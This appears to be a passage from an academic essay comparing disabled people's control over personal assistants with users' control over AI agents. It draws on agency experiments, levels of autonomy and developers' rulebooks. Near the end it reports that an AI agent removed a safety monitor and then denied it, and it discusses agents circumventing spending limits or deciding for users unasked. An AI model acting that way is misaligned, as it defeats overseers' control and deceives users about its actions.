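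An unlimited power of dismissal would also put the assistant at the employer's mercy. O'Shea, writing about disabled employees, gives exposure to summary dismissal as an example of arbitrary power, and the same reasoning applies to assistants. Many assistants are women from disadvantaged backgrounds, some of whom are migrants. Republicans should therefore want to protect assistants against arbitrary dismissal, even though this takes some power away from users. The survey respondents appear to have wanted both protections for assistants and the power to dismiss them. They ranked health and safety protection for assistants second of all 138 features, and rated paid leave and social security for assistants nearly as highly as being able to dismiss them.

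### What a boss needs from other people

Mladenov (2012), in *Personal assistance for disabled people and the understanding of human being*, argues that Ratzka's scheme presupposes a relational view of persons, although Ratzka's picture of the user as a boss seems far removed from relational autonomy. Mladenov examines the model policy that Ratzka edited in 2004. The policy uses individualist language, describing users as customers whose purchasing power makes providers compete, but its detailed provisions assume that people need one another to choose and control their assistance.

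Under the policy, users can bring someone they trust to a needs assessment and rely on other users' advice whenever they deal with the funding agency. They can start with little responsibility and take on more as they develop the skills. The scheme funds training and support for users who want it. Mladenov also points to the policy's provisions for people who cannot manage assistants alone, and concludes that independence, as the movement practises it, is a particular kind of interdependence.

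The provisions for people who cannot manage alone are the weaker part of this argument, because a supporter of the boss model could treat them as exceptions. The provisions for support from other users are stronger, since they apply to people whose ability to decide is not in doubt. Someone who has never had a job may find it daunting to interview an applicant or run a payroll, and can learn from others who have done it. But people can learn from others how to decide and then decide for themselves. Mladenov therefore shows that users depend on other people to become and remain bosses, but not that an assistant's cooperation is part of what makes each decision the user's own.

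Members of the movement disagree about how to regard assistants. In Mladenov's later survey, 22 respondents thought that seeing assistants as "arms and legs" or "staff" helped users' choice and control, 16 thought it a hindrance and 16 gave it a zero. Seeing them as colleagues received 30 positive scores and 12 negative ones, while seeing them as friends or family received 13 positive and 25 negative. A user who treats an assistant as a colleague presumably accepts that cooperation matters, but also keeps some distance.

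Mladenov also argues that users need to act collectively before a law passes to get the money, and afterwards to keep it. In Sofia, activists drafted a local law on personal assistance, which the municipal council passed in July 2007. The authorities amended it in January 2008 and again that November. In 2010, 45 disabled people, most of them users of the scheme, wrote to Bulgaria's ombudsman. They said the scheme had at first helped many people live more independently, but the municipality had since begun to harass them. Mladenov had worked with the Bulgarian movement for nearly ten years and tells the story from its side.

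O'Shea sees a similar danger in a basic income, which could replace dependence on a relative or employer with dependence on the state. He proposes making the income unconditional so that officials cannot use it as leverage. Assistance payments cannot be unconditional in the same way, because they depend on officials' assessments, and users cannot dismiss the officials.

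## Whether control over the how and the when matters to people

Suppose a man asks his home-care agency for help with washing, and the agency sends a carer at ten who washes him at the basin. He chose the goal, and the agency chose only the method and the time, so it could say that it did what he decided. If choosing the goal makes the decision his own, he has lost very little. Ratzka would disagree, since his conditions for personal assistance include control over when and how assistants work. But the independent-living argument depends on people being able to leave some of the how and the when to an assistant without losing much, and critics who stress discretion doubt that they can.

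Psychologists have tested how much people mind not controlling how and when something is done. They mostly study the *sense of agency*, the experience of controlling an action and its effects. Because people can have either this experience or authority without the other, the results are better evidence of what people care about than of who is in charge.

### Taking away the what, the when or the how

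Zhang, Sankaran and Aarts (2023), in *A functional analysis of personal autonomy*, divide the pursuit of a goal into three decisions: what to do, when to act and how to act. In three experiments, another person or an AI could make any of these decisions for the participant. Losing any one of them lowered participants' experienced agency in two of the experiments. In the other, which concerned organisations, it lowered their motivation to pursue the goal. Whether a person or an AI made the decision had a negligible effect.

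In *The impact of restricting 'what', 'when' and 'how' decisions on experienced agency*, Vernhout, Marien and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with institutions in place of individuals. They recruited 150 people online and excluded seven who had read the instructions too quickly. Participants read about five everyday matters: planning a holiday, drawing up a work plan, improving their health, organising a social event and following Covid-19 safety measures. For each matter, a diagram showed whether the participant or an institution decided the what, the when and the how, and participants saw all eight possible combinations. Participants had to think of a suitable institution themselves. For example, an employer might fix the dates of a holiday but leave the destination open.

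After each combination, participants rated their freedom of choice, their control, how restricted their autonomy was and how responsible they would feel if they failed. Vernhout and colleagues averaged the answers into one score from 1 to 7. Participants scored 1.93 points higher when they decided the goal than when the institution did. They scored 1.61 points higher when they decided the method and 1.37 points higher when they decided the timing.

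The goal therefore matters most, but the method and the timing each matter nearly as much. Together they account for about three points, half the width of the scale, which is more than the goal accounts for. (This sum leaves out the interactions between the decisions, which were small by comparison.) On these figures, the man whose agency lets him choose a wash but decides everything else would feel less in control than someone who had to wash but could choose when and how.

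Individual participants differed from the averages, and for some, timing had the largest effect. The same may well have been true of Ratzka, whose evenings in the German institution ended at eight. Vernhout and colleagues also suggest that an institution can partly make up for restricting one decision by freeing another. A city that bans private cars from its centre can stress that visitors may come at any hour and do what they like there. A care agency that can't offer a choice of times could likewise let each client say exactly how they want to be washed.

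A promise of freedom later on seems to help less. In a second experiment, with 95 students in Utrecht, half the participants also read that they would be fully free to enjoy the goal as they wished once they had reached it. This made no difference to their overall scores. Losing control over the goal lowered their scores by 2.12 points, slightly more than the 1.95 points for the other students. Vernhout and colleagues did not check whether the extra sentences had made participants think about their future freedom, and the diagrams may have kept their attention on who was deciding. Still, the result fits the struggle over the slipper in the Dutch nursing home, where the promise of going back to bed afterwards did not persuade the resident.

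The diagrams raise a larger problem for both experiments. Participants who have just seen that an institution decides how a goal is pursued can hardly give the same answer as before when asked how restricted their autonomy is. The scores may be better evidence of what people count as a restriction than of how a restriction feels. Even so, people evidently count the method and the timing, not just the goal, as part of running their own lives.

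An indirect measure gives a different result. People tend to judge a voluntary action and its effect to be closer together in time than they really are, and researchers use this *intentional binding* as a sign of the sense of agency. In *Intentional action and limitation of personal autonomy* (Antusch, Custers and colleagues, 2021), participants pressed keys that produced sounds, with full, partial or no choice over which key to press and when. Binding was moderate to strong throughout, and the researchers found no evidence that the amount of choice affected it. Perhaps people who press a key themselves feel that they did it, no matter who chose the key. But it is uncertain what binding measures. Kong's *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (2026) points out that binding can also arise when an effect is merely predictable, and that it often does not match what people report.

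These experiments vary who decides the method, and leave open or hold constant who performs the task. They can therefore help to establish how far decisional autonomy has to extend, but not whether executional autonomy matters as well. Vernhout and colleagues' participants also only imagined the restrictions and had no particular need of assistance, and planning a holiday under an employer's rules is very different from waiting in bed for a carer.

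### Sharing the controls of a robot arm

Research on assistive robots comes closer to the question of doing. In Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, 24 people used a joystick to guide a robot arm to a small can of tomato paste. The computer knew where the can was and could steer the arm towards it in a straight line. At each moment, the arm followed a blend of the two commands:

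movement = α × the computer's command + (1 − α) × the user's command

α set the computer's share of the steering, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. If the user pushed straight ahead while the can stood to the left, at an α of 0.5 the arm moved in a direction between the two. The arm moved only while the user was pushing the joystick, so even at 1 the user could start and stop it.

Participants made five graded attempts, at α values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, without knowing the setting. After each, they rated on a five-point scale whether the arm had obeyed their will, whether they felt they were controlling it, whether it had moved as they intended and whether they felt they were causing the movement. As the computer's share rose, scores on all four questions fell, but performance improved because the arm took a shorter path. Across the 120 attempts, the correlation between sense of agency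 and path length was 0.52, so the arm tended to take a longer path when the movement felt more like the user's own. On some attempts with a high α, however, the path was close to the shortest possible and the user's rating was still above the middle of the scale.

A robot arm picked up the can in every attempt, even when the user steered. The attempts differed in who chose the arm's path, which is a decision about the how, and the user's share of the physical work of steering changed with it. The results therefore don't establish that people feel less in control because they do less. Collier and colleagues also found lower ratings when the arm's direction differed more from the direction the user had pushed. The participants may have minded the arm moving against their steering more than they minded its help. An independent-living supporter would expect that, since an assistant who takes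 hold of a user's arm and moves it somewhere else is a bad assistant, however efficient the movement.

The questions were also all about movement. Kong distinguishes the experiences of deciding, controlling one's body, and causing an effect, and complains that researchers have almost never measured the first. The researchers told the participants to pick up the tomato paste, so the ratings can't show whether someone who had wanted the can would have felt that the decision was less their own.

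In the last part of the study, participants could set the computer's share of control with a dial while they grasped a water bottle or a golf ball on a tee. They steered entirely by themselves, the setting that gives the strongest sense of agency, in only about 5 per cent of attempts, and left nearly everything to the computer in about 20 per cent. In just over half, the computer's share stayed around 0.5, but the dial also started there, and many participants never touched it during an attempt. People apparently value the feeling of control but will give up some of it to succeed at the task.

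Most of these participants were under 30, and Collier and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to disabled users. But they also describe earlier studies of people who might need such an arm. In one, people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for three weeks, either steering it by hand or letting it work by itself. The automatic arm took significantly less effort, but at the end the average satisfaction score was higher for steering by hand. In another, on robots that help people eat, participants tended to prefer versions that took more work and left them more control. Rehabilitation professionals could read these results as support for their old emphasis on self-care. Ratzka could answer that steering a robot is a way of directing help, and that these people wanted to direct it closely.

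### A robot that the user has taught

*Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating who does a task from who decides how to do it. Yang and colleagues asked 21 people at an American university, aged 18 to 34, to imagine four versions of the same household robot. Participants watched a short video of the robot at work, then rated each version on six questions about topics such as control, predictability, decision making and responsibility. The scores in the table run from 1 to 5 and are derived from the effects that Yang and colleagues estimated.

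| Version of the robot | Who settles how it does the task | Expected sense of agency |
|---|---|---|
| The user steers it by remote control | The user, at the time | 3.4 |
| It works by itself, as the user has taught it | The user, in advance | 2.5 |
| It works by itself, as the manufacturer programmed it | The manufacturer | 1.5 |
| A professional steers it remotely, at times the user books | The professional | 1.4, or 2.6 if the user trusts the professional |

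Involving a third party, whether manufacturer or operator, lowered the sense of agency by about two points, while having the robot act by itself lowered it by less than one. The robot that the user has taught resembles an assistant whom Ratzka has trained. The remote professional resembles an agency carer who comes at the agreed time and does the job in their own way. On this evidence, users who train their helpers keep much of the feeling of control, though they still score nearly a point lower than users who steer the robot themselves.

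The comparison has some limitations. The manufacturer's robot could start a task without a command if it saw the need, so it decided some of what was done as well as how. The taught robot came with a controller that let the user step in, much as an employer can correct an assistant. Some objections to the remote professional were about privacy, since participants did not want a stranger to see their post or learn their address. All the scores were based on descriptions of robots that no participant had used.

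Participants also ranked the four versions for particular tasks, and their answers depended on what could go wrong. For watering plants and fetching the post, they mostly preferred the robots that worked by themselves. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies, or fetching their own medication after an operation, they overwhelmingly wanted to control the robot themselves. "I only trust myself here," one wrote. The woman in the shower sorted her aide's choices in the same way, with the towels at one end and the water temperature at the other. But a few participants ranked the remote control lower because they doubted their skill with it. Someone with an unsteady hand might have good reason to let a trained assistant prepare the snack.

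Watering a plant has the same result whoever does it, but the point of playing a board game with an ill mother was to be the one playing. Her afternoon depends on whether her child is in some sense there. For this task, participants most often wanted to control the robot themselves. One who was considering the other versions asked which robot "best represents me".

### Giving the order while someone else acts

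*Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) studied pairs in which one person decided and the other acted, though in a laboratory setting very unlike care. Thirty-six women, in groups of three, took turns as commander, agent and "victim". In one condition, the commander watched while the agent chose whether to press a key that gave the victim a painful shock and earned the agent five cents. In the other, the commander chose, told the agent what to do, and earned the money. A tone followed each key press, and both the commander and the agent estimated the delay between the press and the tone. Shorter estimates are a sign of stronger binding between the two events, and so perhaps of a stronger sense of agency.

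| Role | Average estimate of the delay | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Agent who chose freely | 437 milliseconds | 89% |
| Commander who gave the order | 477 milliseconds | 81.5% |
| Agent who obeyed | 487 milliseconds | 41% |
| Commander who only watched | 475 milliseconds | Not asked |

The commanders reported feeling about as responsible as agents who had acted freely (81.5 versus 89 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant). But their estimates of the delay, the indirect measure, were no shorter when they had given the order than when they had only watched.

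The responsibility ratings are more relevant to the independent-living position than the time estimates, because responsibility usually goes with authority. The time estimates may reflect little more than who pressed the key, since a commander does not feel the key move and doesn't know exactly when the agent will press it. She also has a motive to distance herself from the result, unlike a woman who asks for help with her hair.

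*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) gives a further reason for caution about the time estimates. In its experiment, the same participants sometimes decided which order to give and sometimes only passed on an order from the experimenter. As intermediaries, they were messengers in the German lawyers' sense, with nothing to decide. Their estimates of the delay did not differ between the two roles, whether a human or a robot carried out the order, so such estimates cannot be used to find out whether someone has kept a decision.

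Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023), in *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, reviewed 161 papers on human-computer interaction from 1990 to 2022. They distinguish *execution*, meaning active involvement in a task, from *decision*, much as Collopy did. In two of the papers, designers had split a computer game between one player who gave directions and another who acted on them. The designers of one game worried that the acting player would feel like a mere "executor", but the players giving directions said they would like more agency in the action, such as shooting monsters and rescuing people. In the other game, control passed to the player who made the decisions, but the acting player also gained agency by visibly affecting the game world.

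People play games for the action, so a player who only gives orders misses the point of playing. Few people feel that way about having their hair washed, but Bennett and colleagues found the same complaint outside games. Several papers reported that people had less agency when they helped make a decision but not carry it out. Among people in supported living, doing things for themselves supported both their agency and their sense of who they were. People who communicated with assistance or used intelligent technologies lost some flexibility when they gave up the execution, presumably because it is easier to change one's mind while doing something than while having it done.

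It is hard to say how much weight this deserves. Only about a third of the 161 papers in the review defined agency or autonomy explicitly, and some used "agency" to mean deciding in one passage and acting in another. None followed people over a long period or compared their well-being before and after they used a technology, so the review can't show whether people who stop doing things themselves are eventually worse off.

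### Feeling in control and being in control

People can feel in control of movements they neither chose nor made. *Ageing and agency* describes an experiment in which a participant sits still in front of a mirror while an experimenter, hidden behind, extends her own arms where the participant's would be. Through headphones, the participant hears a movement announced before the hands move. Participants feel more control over the hands when the announcements are correct. An aide who says "I'm going to lift your arm now" may produce a little of the same feeling. The warning is useful if the shoulder hurts, but it gives the person being helped no say unless the aide waits for an answer. Bennett and colleagues caution that an organisation could use the feeling of autonomy to justify giving people less choice.

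Supporters of independent living can therefore reply to the robot studies that feeling less in control is not the same as losing authority. The reply is fair, but if they make it, they cannot also cite high ratings as proof that users have kept their authority. They can still claim that people care about the range of decisions that Ratzka wanted users to have. Vernhout and colleagues' results count against a care service that lets users choose goals but fixes the rest, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest why training an assistant personally might be worth a user's trouble.

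The same results support the view that carrying out a decision means making more decisions, but less strongly than they first appear to. The scenarios described an institution openly taking full control of the how or the when, and did not cover smaller choices, such as a helper washing someone's left arm before their right. People may care a great deal about the method as a whole but hardly at all about most of the choices within it. The Food for Peace volunteer did not even care about the timing of her bath.

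Two findings give some support to the view that doing a task is part of autonomy. The taught robot scored lower than the one the user steered, even though the user had decided how the taught robot should work, and there were players who wanted to do more than give orders. These studies offer no support for Naik and his co-authors' claim about planning, because none of them looked at people who struggle to start a task or put its steps in order. Even where people preferred to act for themselves, the preference varied with the task, and Collier and colleagues' participants gave up some of the steering when they had the choice.

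Trust also made a large difference in Yang and colleagues' study. Users who trusted the remote professional had a sense of agency 1.25 points higher on average, enough to match what users felt with a robot they had taught. This fits the relational view that a responsive helper can extend a person's autonomy. A republican would point out that the professional has the same control over the robot whether or not the user trusts them.

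## How the distinction fits a user and an AI agent

Several writers have compared AI with the help that disabled people receive. In *Disability Community Has Long Wrestled with 'Helpful' Technologies*, Elaine Short, a disabled robotics researcher at Tufts University, recommends treating AI as an assistive technology, like a wheelchair. Short argues that disabled people have had to think harder than most about what it means to need help, and that anyone who uses AI could learn from them. For example, they know what it is like to be helped by people who don't listen, and some have put spikes on their wheelchair handles to stop others from pushing them unasked.

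Short wants assistive robots to treat the user as "an equal partner". Ratzka asked for more than that, since a boss has the last word and an equal partner does not. But Short also wants people "in the driver's seat", and her lab's work suggests how a user can be both. A joystick moves only back and forth and from side to side, while a robot arm can move in almost as many ways as a human one, so the computer has to predict what the user is trying to do. Short's team found that users soon noticed this help, tried to understand it and worked with it to get what they wanted, whereas earlier researchers had assumed that users would ignore it. The user and the computer are partners in carrying out the movement, but the user decides what it is for. If a robot has been trained to carry a cup of water, for example, people can even get it to pour the water over their plants.

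An (2025), in *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction*, cites Collopy for the idea that people still exercise autonomy when they delegate tasks to others who can execute their decisions. This covers a user who delegates a task to an AI agent, but it does not obviously cover one who delegates a choice. Older people in the studies An cites were wary of handing over choices. Many preferred agents that acted only when asked, and some who liked reminders to exercise insisted on being able to turn them off. They also cared about what an agent told other people, and one said, "I'd like agents to tell whoever that I'm a happy person."

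In *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) analysed 90 papers on assistive technology and social life and found that researchers often used "autonomy" to mean operating a device without help, much as the nurse in São Paulo used it to mean shopping and showering alone. They propose "relational sovereignty" as a better aim. People have it when they can choose whether to act alone or with others, and on what terms, and when other people and infrastructure uphold that choice. A designer would then ask whether people get to decide, rather than whether they can do the task.

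The São Paulo geriatrician asked who decides, and Jang and colleagues also consider infrastructure, which matters a good deal for AI. A video-meeting platform can let a person who stutters join a meeting but favour fluent speakers so heavily that the person never finishes a sentence. In one paper that Jang and colleagues review, people who stutter proposed an "I'm not done" signal to hold their turn. Similarly, a user may be free to give an AI agent any instruction, while the company behind the agent decides which instructions take effect.

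### Who decides what when an agent books a trip

Suppose a man in Dublin asks an AI agent to book him a trip to Lisbon for his sister's birthday. He wants to fly out on Friday and back on Monday, and to stay somewhere quiet near her flat for under 120 euros a night. He asks to see some flights before the agent pays for one, but lets the agent choose the hotel.

| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Going to Lisbon for the birthday | The user decides |
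| The days of travel and the limit on the hotel's price | The user decides |
| Which websites to search | The agent decides within its mandate |
| Which flights to leave off the list | The agent decides within its mandate |
| Which of the three listed flights to take | The user decides |
| Entering his name and paying for that flight | The agent only executes |
| Aisle or window seat | The agent decides within its mandate |
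| Which hotel to book | The agent decides within its mandate |
| Whether to take a cheaper room rate that allows no refund | The agent decides, perhaps without his knowing that there was a choice |
| Putting the bookings in his calendar | The agent only executes |
| Whether to fly on Thursday if the airline cancels Friday's flight | The user decides, if the agent asks him |

German lawyers would compare the agent to a messenger when it buys the flight the user picked, and to a representative when it picks the hotel itself. It acts as a representative for much more of the trip. An aide who helps someone shower does mostly physical work and makes choices in the course of it. A web browser can already do nearly all the work of carrying out a booking, so an agent that books a trip is mainly useful for making choices.

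Developers' own definitions support this. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic describes systems that keep "control over how they accomplish tasks". By Anthropic's definition, anyone who uses an agent gives up at least some control over how a task is done. Vernhout and colleagues' participants minded losing control over the method nearly as much as losing control over the goal, but an institution had taken it from them, whereas the man in Dublin chose to give it up to save himself an evening of comparing hotels.

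The agent could even take over the first row of the table, forming the intention. An describes an agent that learns from a user's past actions and forms both the intention and the plan. Such an agent might find the birthday in the man's calendar and book the trip before he had thought of going. He might be delighted, but like the Swedish client whose carer put away the linen, he would have had a desire fulfilled without deciding anything.

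### From operator to observer

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by which of five roles they leave to the user. Its running example is an agent that helps with a research report, but the roles also apply to the trip.

| The user's role | How the booking goes | Who picks the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | He plans and searches. The agent compares fares when he asks, and buys nothing without his approval. | The user |
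| Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, he edits it, and they divide the work. He can take over the agent's share at any time. | Whoever has that part of the work |
| Consultant | The agent plans and books, and asks about his preferences on the way. He can pause it and request changes, but may have no way of taking over. | The agent, after hearing what he wants |
| Approver | The agent picks a flight and asks him to confirm it, provided that he or the agent has marked the purchase as needing approval. | The agent, subject to his veto |
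| Observer | The agent books everything. He can read a log of its actions and switch it off. | The agent |

The decisions in a trip do not all pass to the agent at the same role. The man sets the goal in every role, since the same request starts all five versions. Once he is a consultant, the agent leads the planning, but it still asks what he wants before it chooses, so he can settle the flight if he has firm views and states them. Once he is an approver, the agent chooses the flight before it turns to him, so that decision has passed to the agent even though he can refuse the choice.

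Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference between a consultant and an approver with the format of a research report. An agent might ask a consultant what format to use, but it would tell an approver that the report will be a casual document with bullet points and ask for confirmation. An approver who says no gets a list of alternatives, which makes the veto useful. But Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will stop paying attention and approve requests automatically. They also point out that an agent needing only a simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs none.

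A user can hold several roles in one task. The man in Dublin is roughly a consultant about the flight and an observer about the hotel. This seems sensible if he cares about his arrival time but has little preference about the hotel. It would suit him badly if he were a light sleeper and the agent relied on the hotel's own advertising to judge whether it was quiet.

The man's role also need not depend on how capable the agent is. Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action. If the man is left only to approve actions, somebody designed the agent that way. They propose *autonomy certificates*, in which an independent body would test an agent and state the highest level of autonomy at which it can operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate when the agent got new tools. The man could learn from a certificate beforehand which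 decisions he was likely to keep, but not whether the agent would make the others for his benefit.

### What can stay with the user

The independent-living argument does not depend on the assistant being human. If the man decides where to go, when, and how much to pay for his room, the trip is his, whether a niece, a travel agent or software makes the bookings.

Software may keep to a limit more reliably than a person does. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* describes a shopper and an online retailer agreeing on a spending limit for the shopper's agent. If the agent tries to spend more, the retailer's system raises an alert. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that most American states have enacted, the shopper may be able to reverse the purchase if the retailer skipped a check the two had agreed on. Unlike the seller who held the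 German firm to its employee's 20,000-euro order, this retailer knows about the limit.

Standing instructions should also take less work with an agent. The woman in the shower has to explain herself again to every new aide, whereas the man has to tell an agent with a memory only once that he likes an aisle seat. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI wants its models to use past conversations this way without letting them override the details of the present request. So if the man asks for a window seat this time, the agent should follow that request rather than his old preference.

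The user can also stop the agent, since even a user who only observes has an off-switch. The man in the remote village could not risk offending the only carer for miles around. A user does not need to offer an agent sweets, and can usually switch to another agent if the first does badly. But an off-switch only prevents further actions, so it will not recover the money for a booked room that cannot be cancelled.

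An agent might supply the planning that some people find difficult. Researchers have tried to help older people with medication, among other things. An agent could help the 76-year-old man with his tablets in this way, but it would face the same puzzle as a human helper when he answered "later".

### Where an agent is unlike a human helper

The man picks one of three flights, but the agent has already discarded the others. Human helpers also narrow choices. An aide who asks "shower or basin?" has left out the bath, but the woman can see the bathroom for herself, while the man relies on what the agent puts on his screen. An breaks down a search for health information to show how much an agent might take over. At one extreme, the agent searches the sources the user names and passes on the top results. At the other, it chooses the sources from the user's past searches, writes the queries, and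 highlights what it expects the user to find interesting. The user still decides what to do about the illness, but may never learn what the agent left out. Checking would mean searching again without the agent, which would use up the time the agent was supposed to save.

An agent's guesses may also suit some people better than others. Short points out that AI systems generally work best for people who are well represented in their training data, and disabled people often are not. Some robots, for example, fail to account for wheelchair users. If the man in Dublin used a wheelchair, an agent that filled the gaps in his request with what most travellers want might book him a hotel with steps at the door. He would have to spell out more than other travellers to get an equally good trip. The woman in the shower already has to make this kind of extra effort, and an agent could add to it.

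An agent's speed makes it harder to correct. The woman can say "too hot" while the water is running, but an agent can search, choose and pay before the man has finished reading its first message. Consumer Reports explains that the American act already allows contracts that no person has looked at, because it defines an electronic agent as one that acts "without review or action by an individual". Consumer Reports also expects users' agents to negotiate with sellers' agents, which would make the process even harder for anyone to follow.

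If the man cannot correct the agent as it works, he has to set limits beforehand or have it pause to check with him. Limits cover only what he has thought of. He named a price for the hotel, for example, but said nothing about refunds. Pauses depend on whether the agent can recognise which actions matter enough to interrupt him, which Feng and colleagues concede is hard to do reliably. An aide who notices a red patch on a client's heel has the same difficulty, though she has only one client to watch and works at a human pace.

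The man also chose an agent that a company had already trained, whereas Ratzka trains his assistants himself. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries for its models, developers who build products on the models direct them within those boundaries, and users direct the work subject to both. This is closer to home care than to personal assistance. A travel company could restrict its agent to partner hotels, as the Swedish municipality restricted its carers to the microwave, and the agent would never offer him the guesthouse on his sister's street. Some boundaries protect him or other people, and he might well agree to them if asked. A republican would still object that the company can change them whenever it likes.

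Another difference concerns the user's own abilities. The woman with arthritis loses no skill when an aide opens her packet of tablets, because she could not open it anyway. The man in Dublin could have booked his own flight. If he never does it again, he may lose the skill, including the ability to see that 35 minutes is too short to change planes in Madrid. Losing executional autonomy would then reduce his decisional autonomy too, because he could no longer judge what he was approving. The independent-living argument does not cover this, since its central cases are people who need the help.

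Feng and colleagues therefore recommend the operator's and collaborator's roles for people who want to learn or keep a skill. Someone practising a language would do better to write in it than to have an agent translate everything. But not every skill is worth keeping. Ratzka would let each person choose which tasks to do themselves, and many people would gladly stop comparing air fares. The man needs to know enough to catch a bad booking, which is less than he would need to know to book everything himself.

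### What developers' rules say about whose decision counts

Several developers publish rules for how their models should treat a user's decisions. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models must understand people's intentions so that they can exercise judgement where instructions do not cover a situation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. According to Mowshowitz, users can now explicitly override even the rule about controlling an action's side effects.

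A model that interprets intentions could easily start making decisions in the user's name. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which OpenAI tries to prevent this. A model that only follows its instructions literally is of little use in situations the user did not foresee, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines the person's agency. So the model may point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

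For the trip, this means the agent can warn the man that a six o'clock flight means getting up at three, but it should not book the ten o'clock flight just because it expects him to agree later. The facilitators who steadied other people's hands made a similar mistake when they mistook their own sentences for the speakers' decisions. OpenAI's passage probably separates prediction from decision more clearly than most guidance for human carers does.

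The passage helps less with the hotel. The man has set only a few conditions for it, so the agent can only predict what he would like. OpenAI tells the model to check with people when they might not endorse a request on reflection, and to seek clarification as needed, but the model must still judge when it is needed. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases.

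Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the rules in OpenAI's document with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. A model of good character should keep to the man's choice of the six o'clock flight as reliably as one that follows a rule, and it may do better in cases that no rule covers. But a rule gives the man something definite to point to if the agent books the later flight.

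In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) links the draft to growing industry concern about controlling future AI. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that followed it and found no room under 120 euros would have to come back without a booking, and could not take a room at 150 and split the payment to get past the limit. Under OpenAI's document, its models should likewise support attempts to correct them or shut them down, and should not evade a restriction by delegating the forbidden step.

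"Human control" by itself means only that people outrank the machine. The man in Dublin also needs to know which people, because if the travel company wants him in a partner hotel and he wants the guesthouse, a human is in control either way. OpenAI's chain of command openly ranks the developer's limits above the user's wishes, so the user has a great deal of authority, but only within limits that other people have set.

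These documents are better evidence of what developers want than of what their agents do. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Constantin notes that OpenAI had disclosed, a week before the revision, that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. The companies can also rewrite their rules, as OpenAI did in October. A user who relies on those rules alone has no guarantee of good treatment, much like the man in the village whose carer had always been kind.

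### What a duty of loyalty would add

Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation that is exploring whether to develop its own agents, suggests that personal AI agents could come with a *duty of loyalty*. The duty would require the company providing the agent to run it in the user's best interests, as a trustee must act for a beneficiary. Consumer Reports gives travel booking as one example.

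Suppose two hotels in Lisbon meet all the man's conditions, and one of them pays the agent's provider a commission. The agent can book that hotel without disobeying him. Under a duty of loyalty, the provider could not let the commission influence the choice. The duty therefore covers the choices an instruction leaves open, where the user's authority is weakest and more detailed instructions are the least practical remedy. It would apply equally to the three flights on the list and to those the agent left out.

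Who owes the duty depends partly on how the agent is set up. Consumer Reports warns that if the agent logs in with the man's own passwords, it may be unclear whether he, the provider or the seller is responsible for a mistake. If the provider instead acts openly as an intermediary, with its own identity and permissions granted by the man, it is his agent in the legal sense and may owe him a duty of reasonable care and competence. Consumer Reports thinks this arrangement makes responsibility clearer, but it would require new technical standards and wide agreement among companies. The arrangement would provide some of the accountability that republicans ask of human helpers.

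A person's best interests can also conflict with their decisions. Mrs White's nurse was presumably thinking of her patient's interests when she brought up assisted living, but Mrs White turned it down. An agent loyal only to the man's interests might refuse to book the six o'clock flight because he sleeps badly. To protect his decisional autonomy, a duty of loyalty would have to put his decisions first and let his interests guide only the choices he has not made. OpenAI's rule about predictions and this duty would therefore work better together than alone, since the rule protects his choice of flight and the duty covers the hotel, which he left to the agent.

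Even then, he could usually enforce the duty only after something had gone wrong. Like the complaints procedures that O'Shea doubts, a lawsuit is slow. A court might order the provider to pay for a bad booking, but by then the man would have missed his sister's birthday.

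## Whether users of AI agents keep the decision

The man in Dublin chose his flight himself and left the hotel to the agent. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of which decisions other people would keep and which they would delegate. The participants were 289 adults in the United States who had used AI before. The survey used 45 scenarios written for the study, covering nine areas of life, from booking a trip to coping with emotional distress. Each person answered the same questions about one randomly chosen scenario from each area.

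### What people would hand over

The main question was how much of a task people would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task), travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37. Work, physical health and creative projects averaged just under 2, and mental health and emotional support had the lowest average, at 1.51. People would hand over the entire task in 15 per cent of cases and none of it in 16 per cent. Opinions about money were split, with 17 per cent willing to let the AI do everything and 19 per cent unwilling to let it do anything.

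Wheeler and colleagues think a single scale is too coarse, because four things can vary separately:

- *execution*: how much of the task the AI performs;
- *collaboration*: how far the person stays involved;
- *leadership*: how far the AI directs the work;
- *authority*: whether important actions stay open to the person's approval, review or veto.

In the ratings, people who thought a task needed more collaboration did not want the AI to do less of it, once other factors were taken into account. We would expect this from Collopy's distinction between decisional and executional autonomy, since a person can closely direct a task that someone else carries out.

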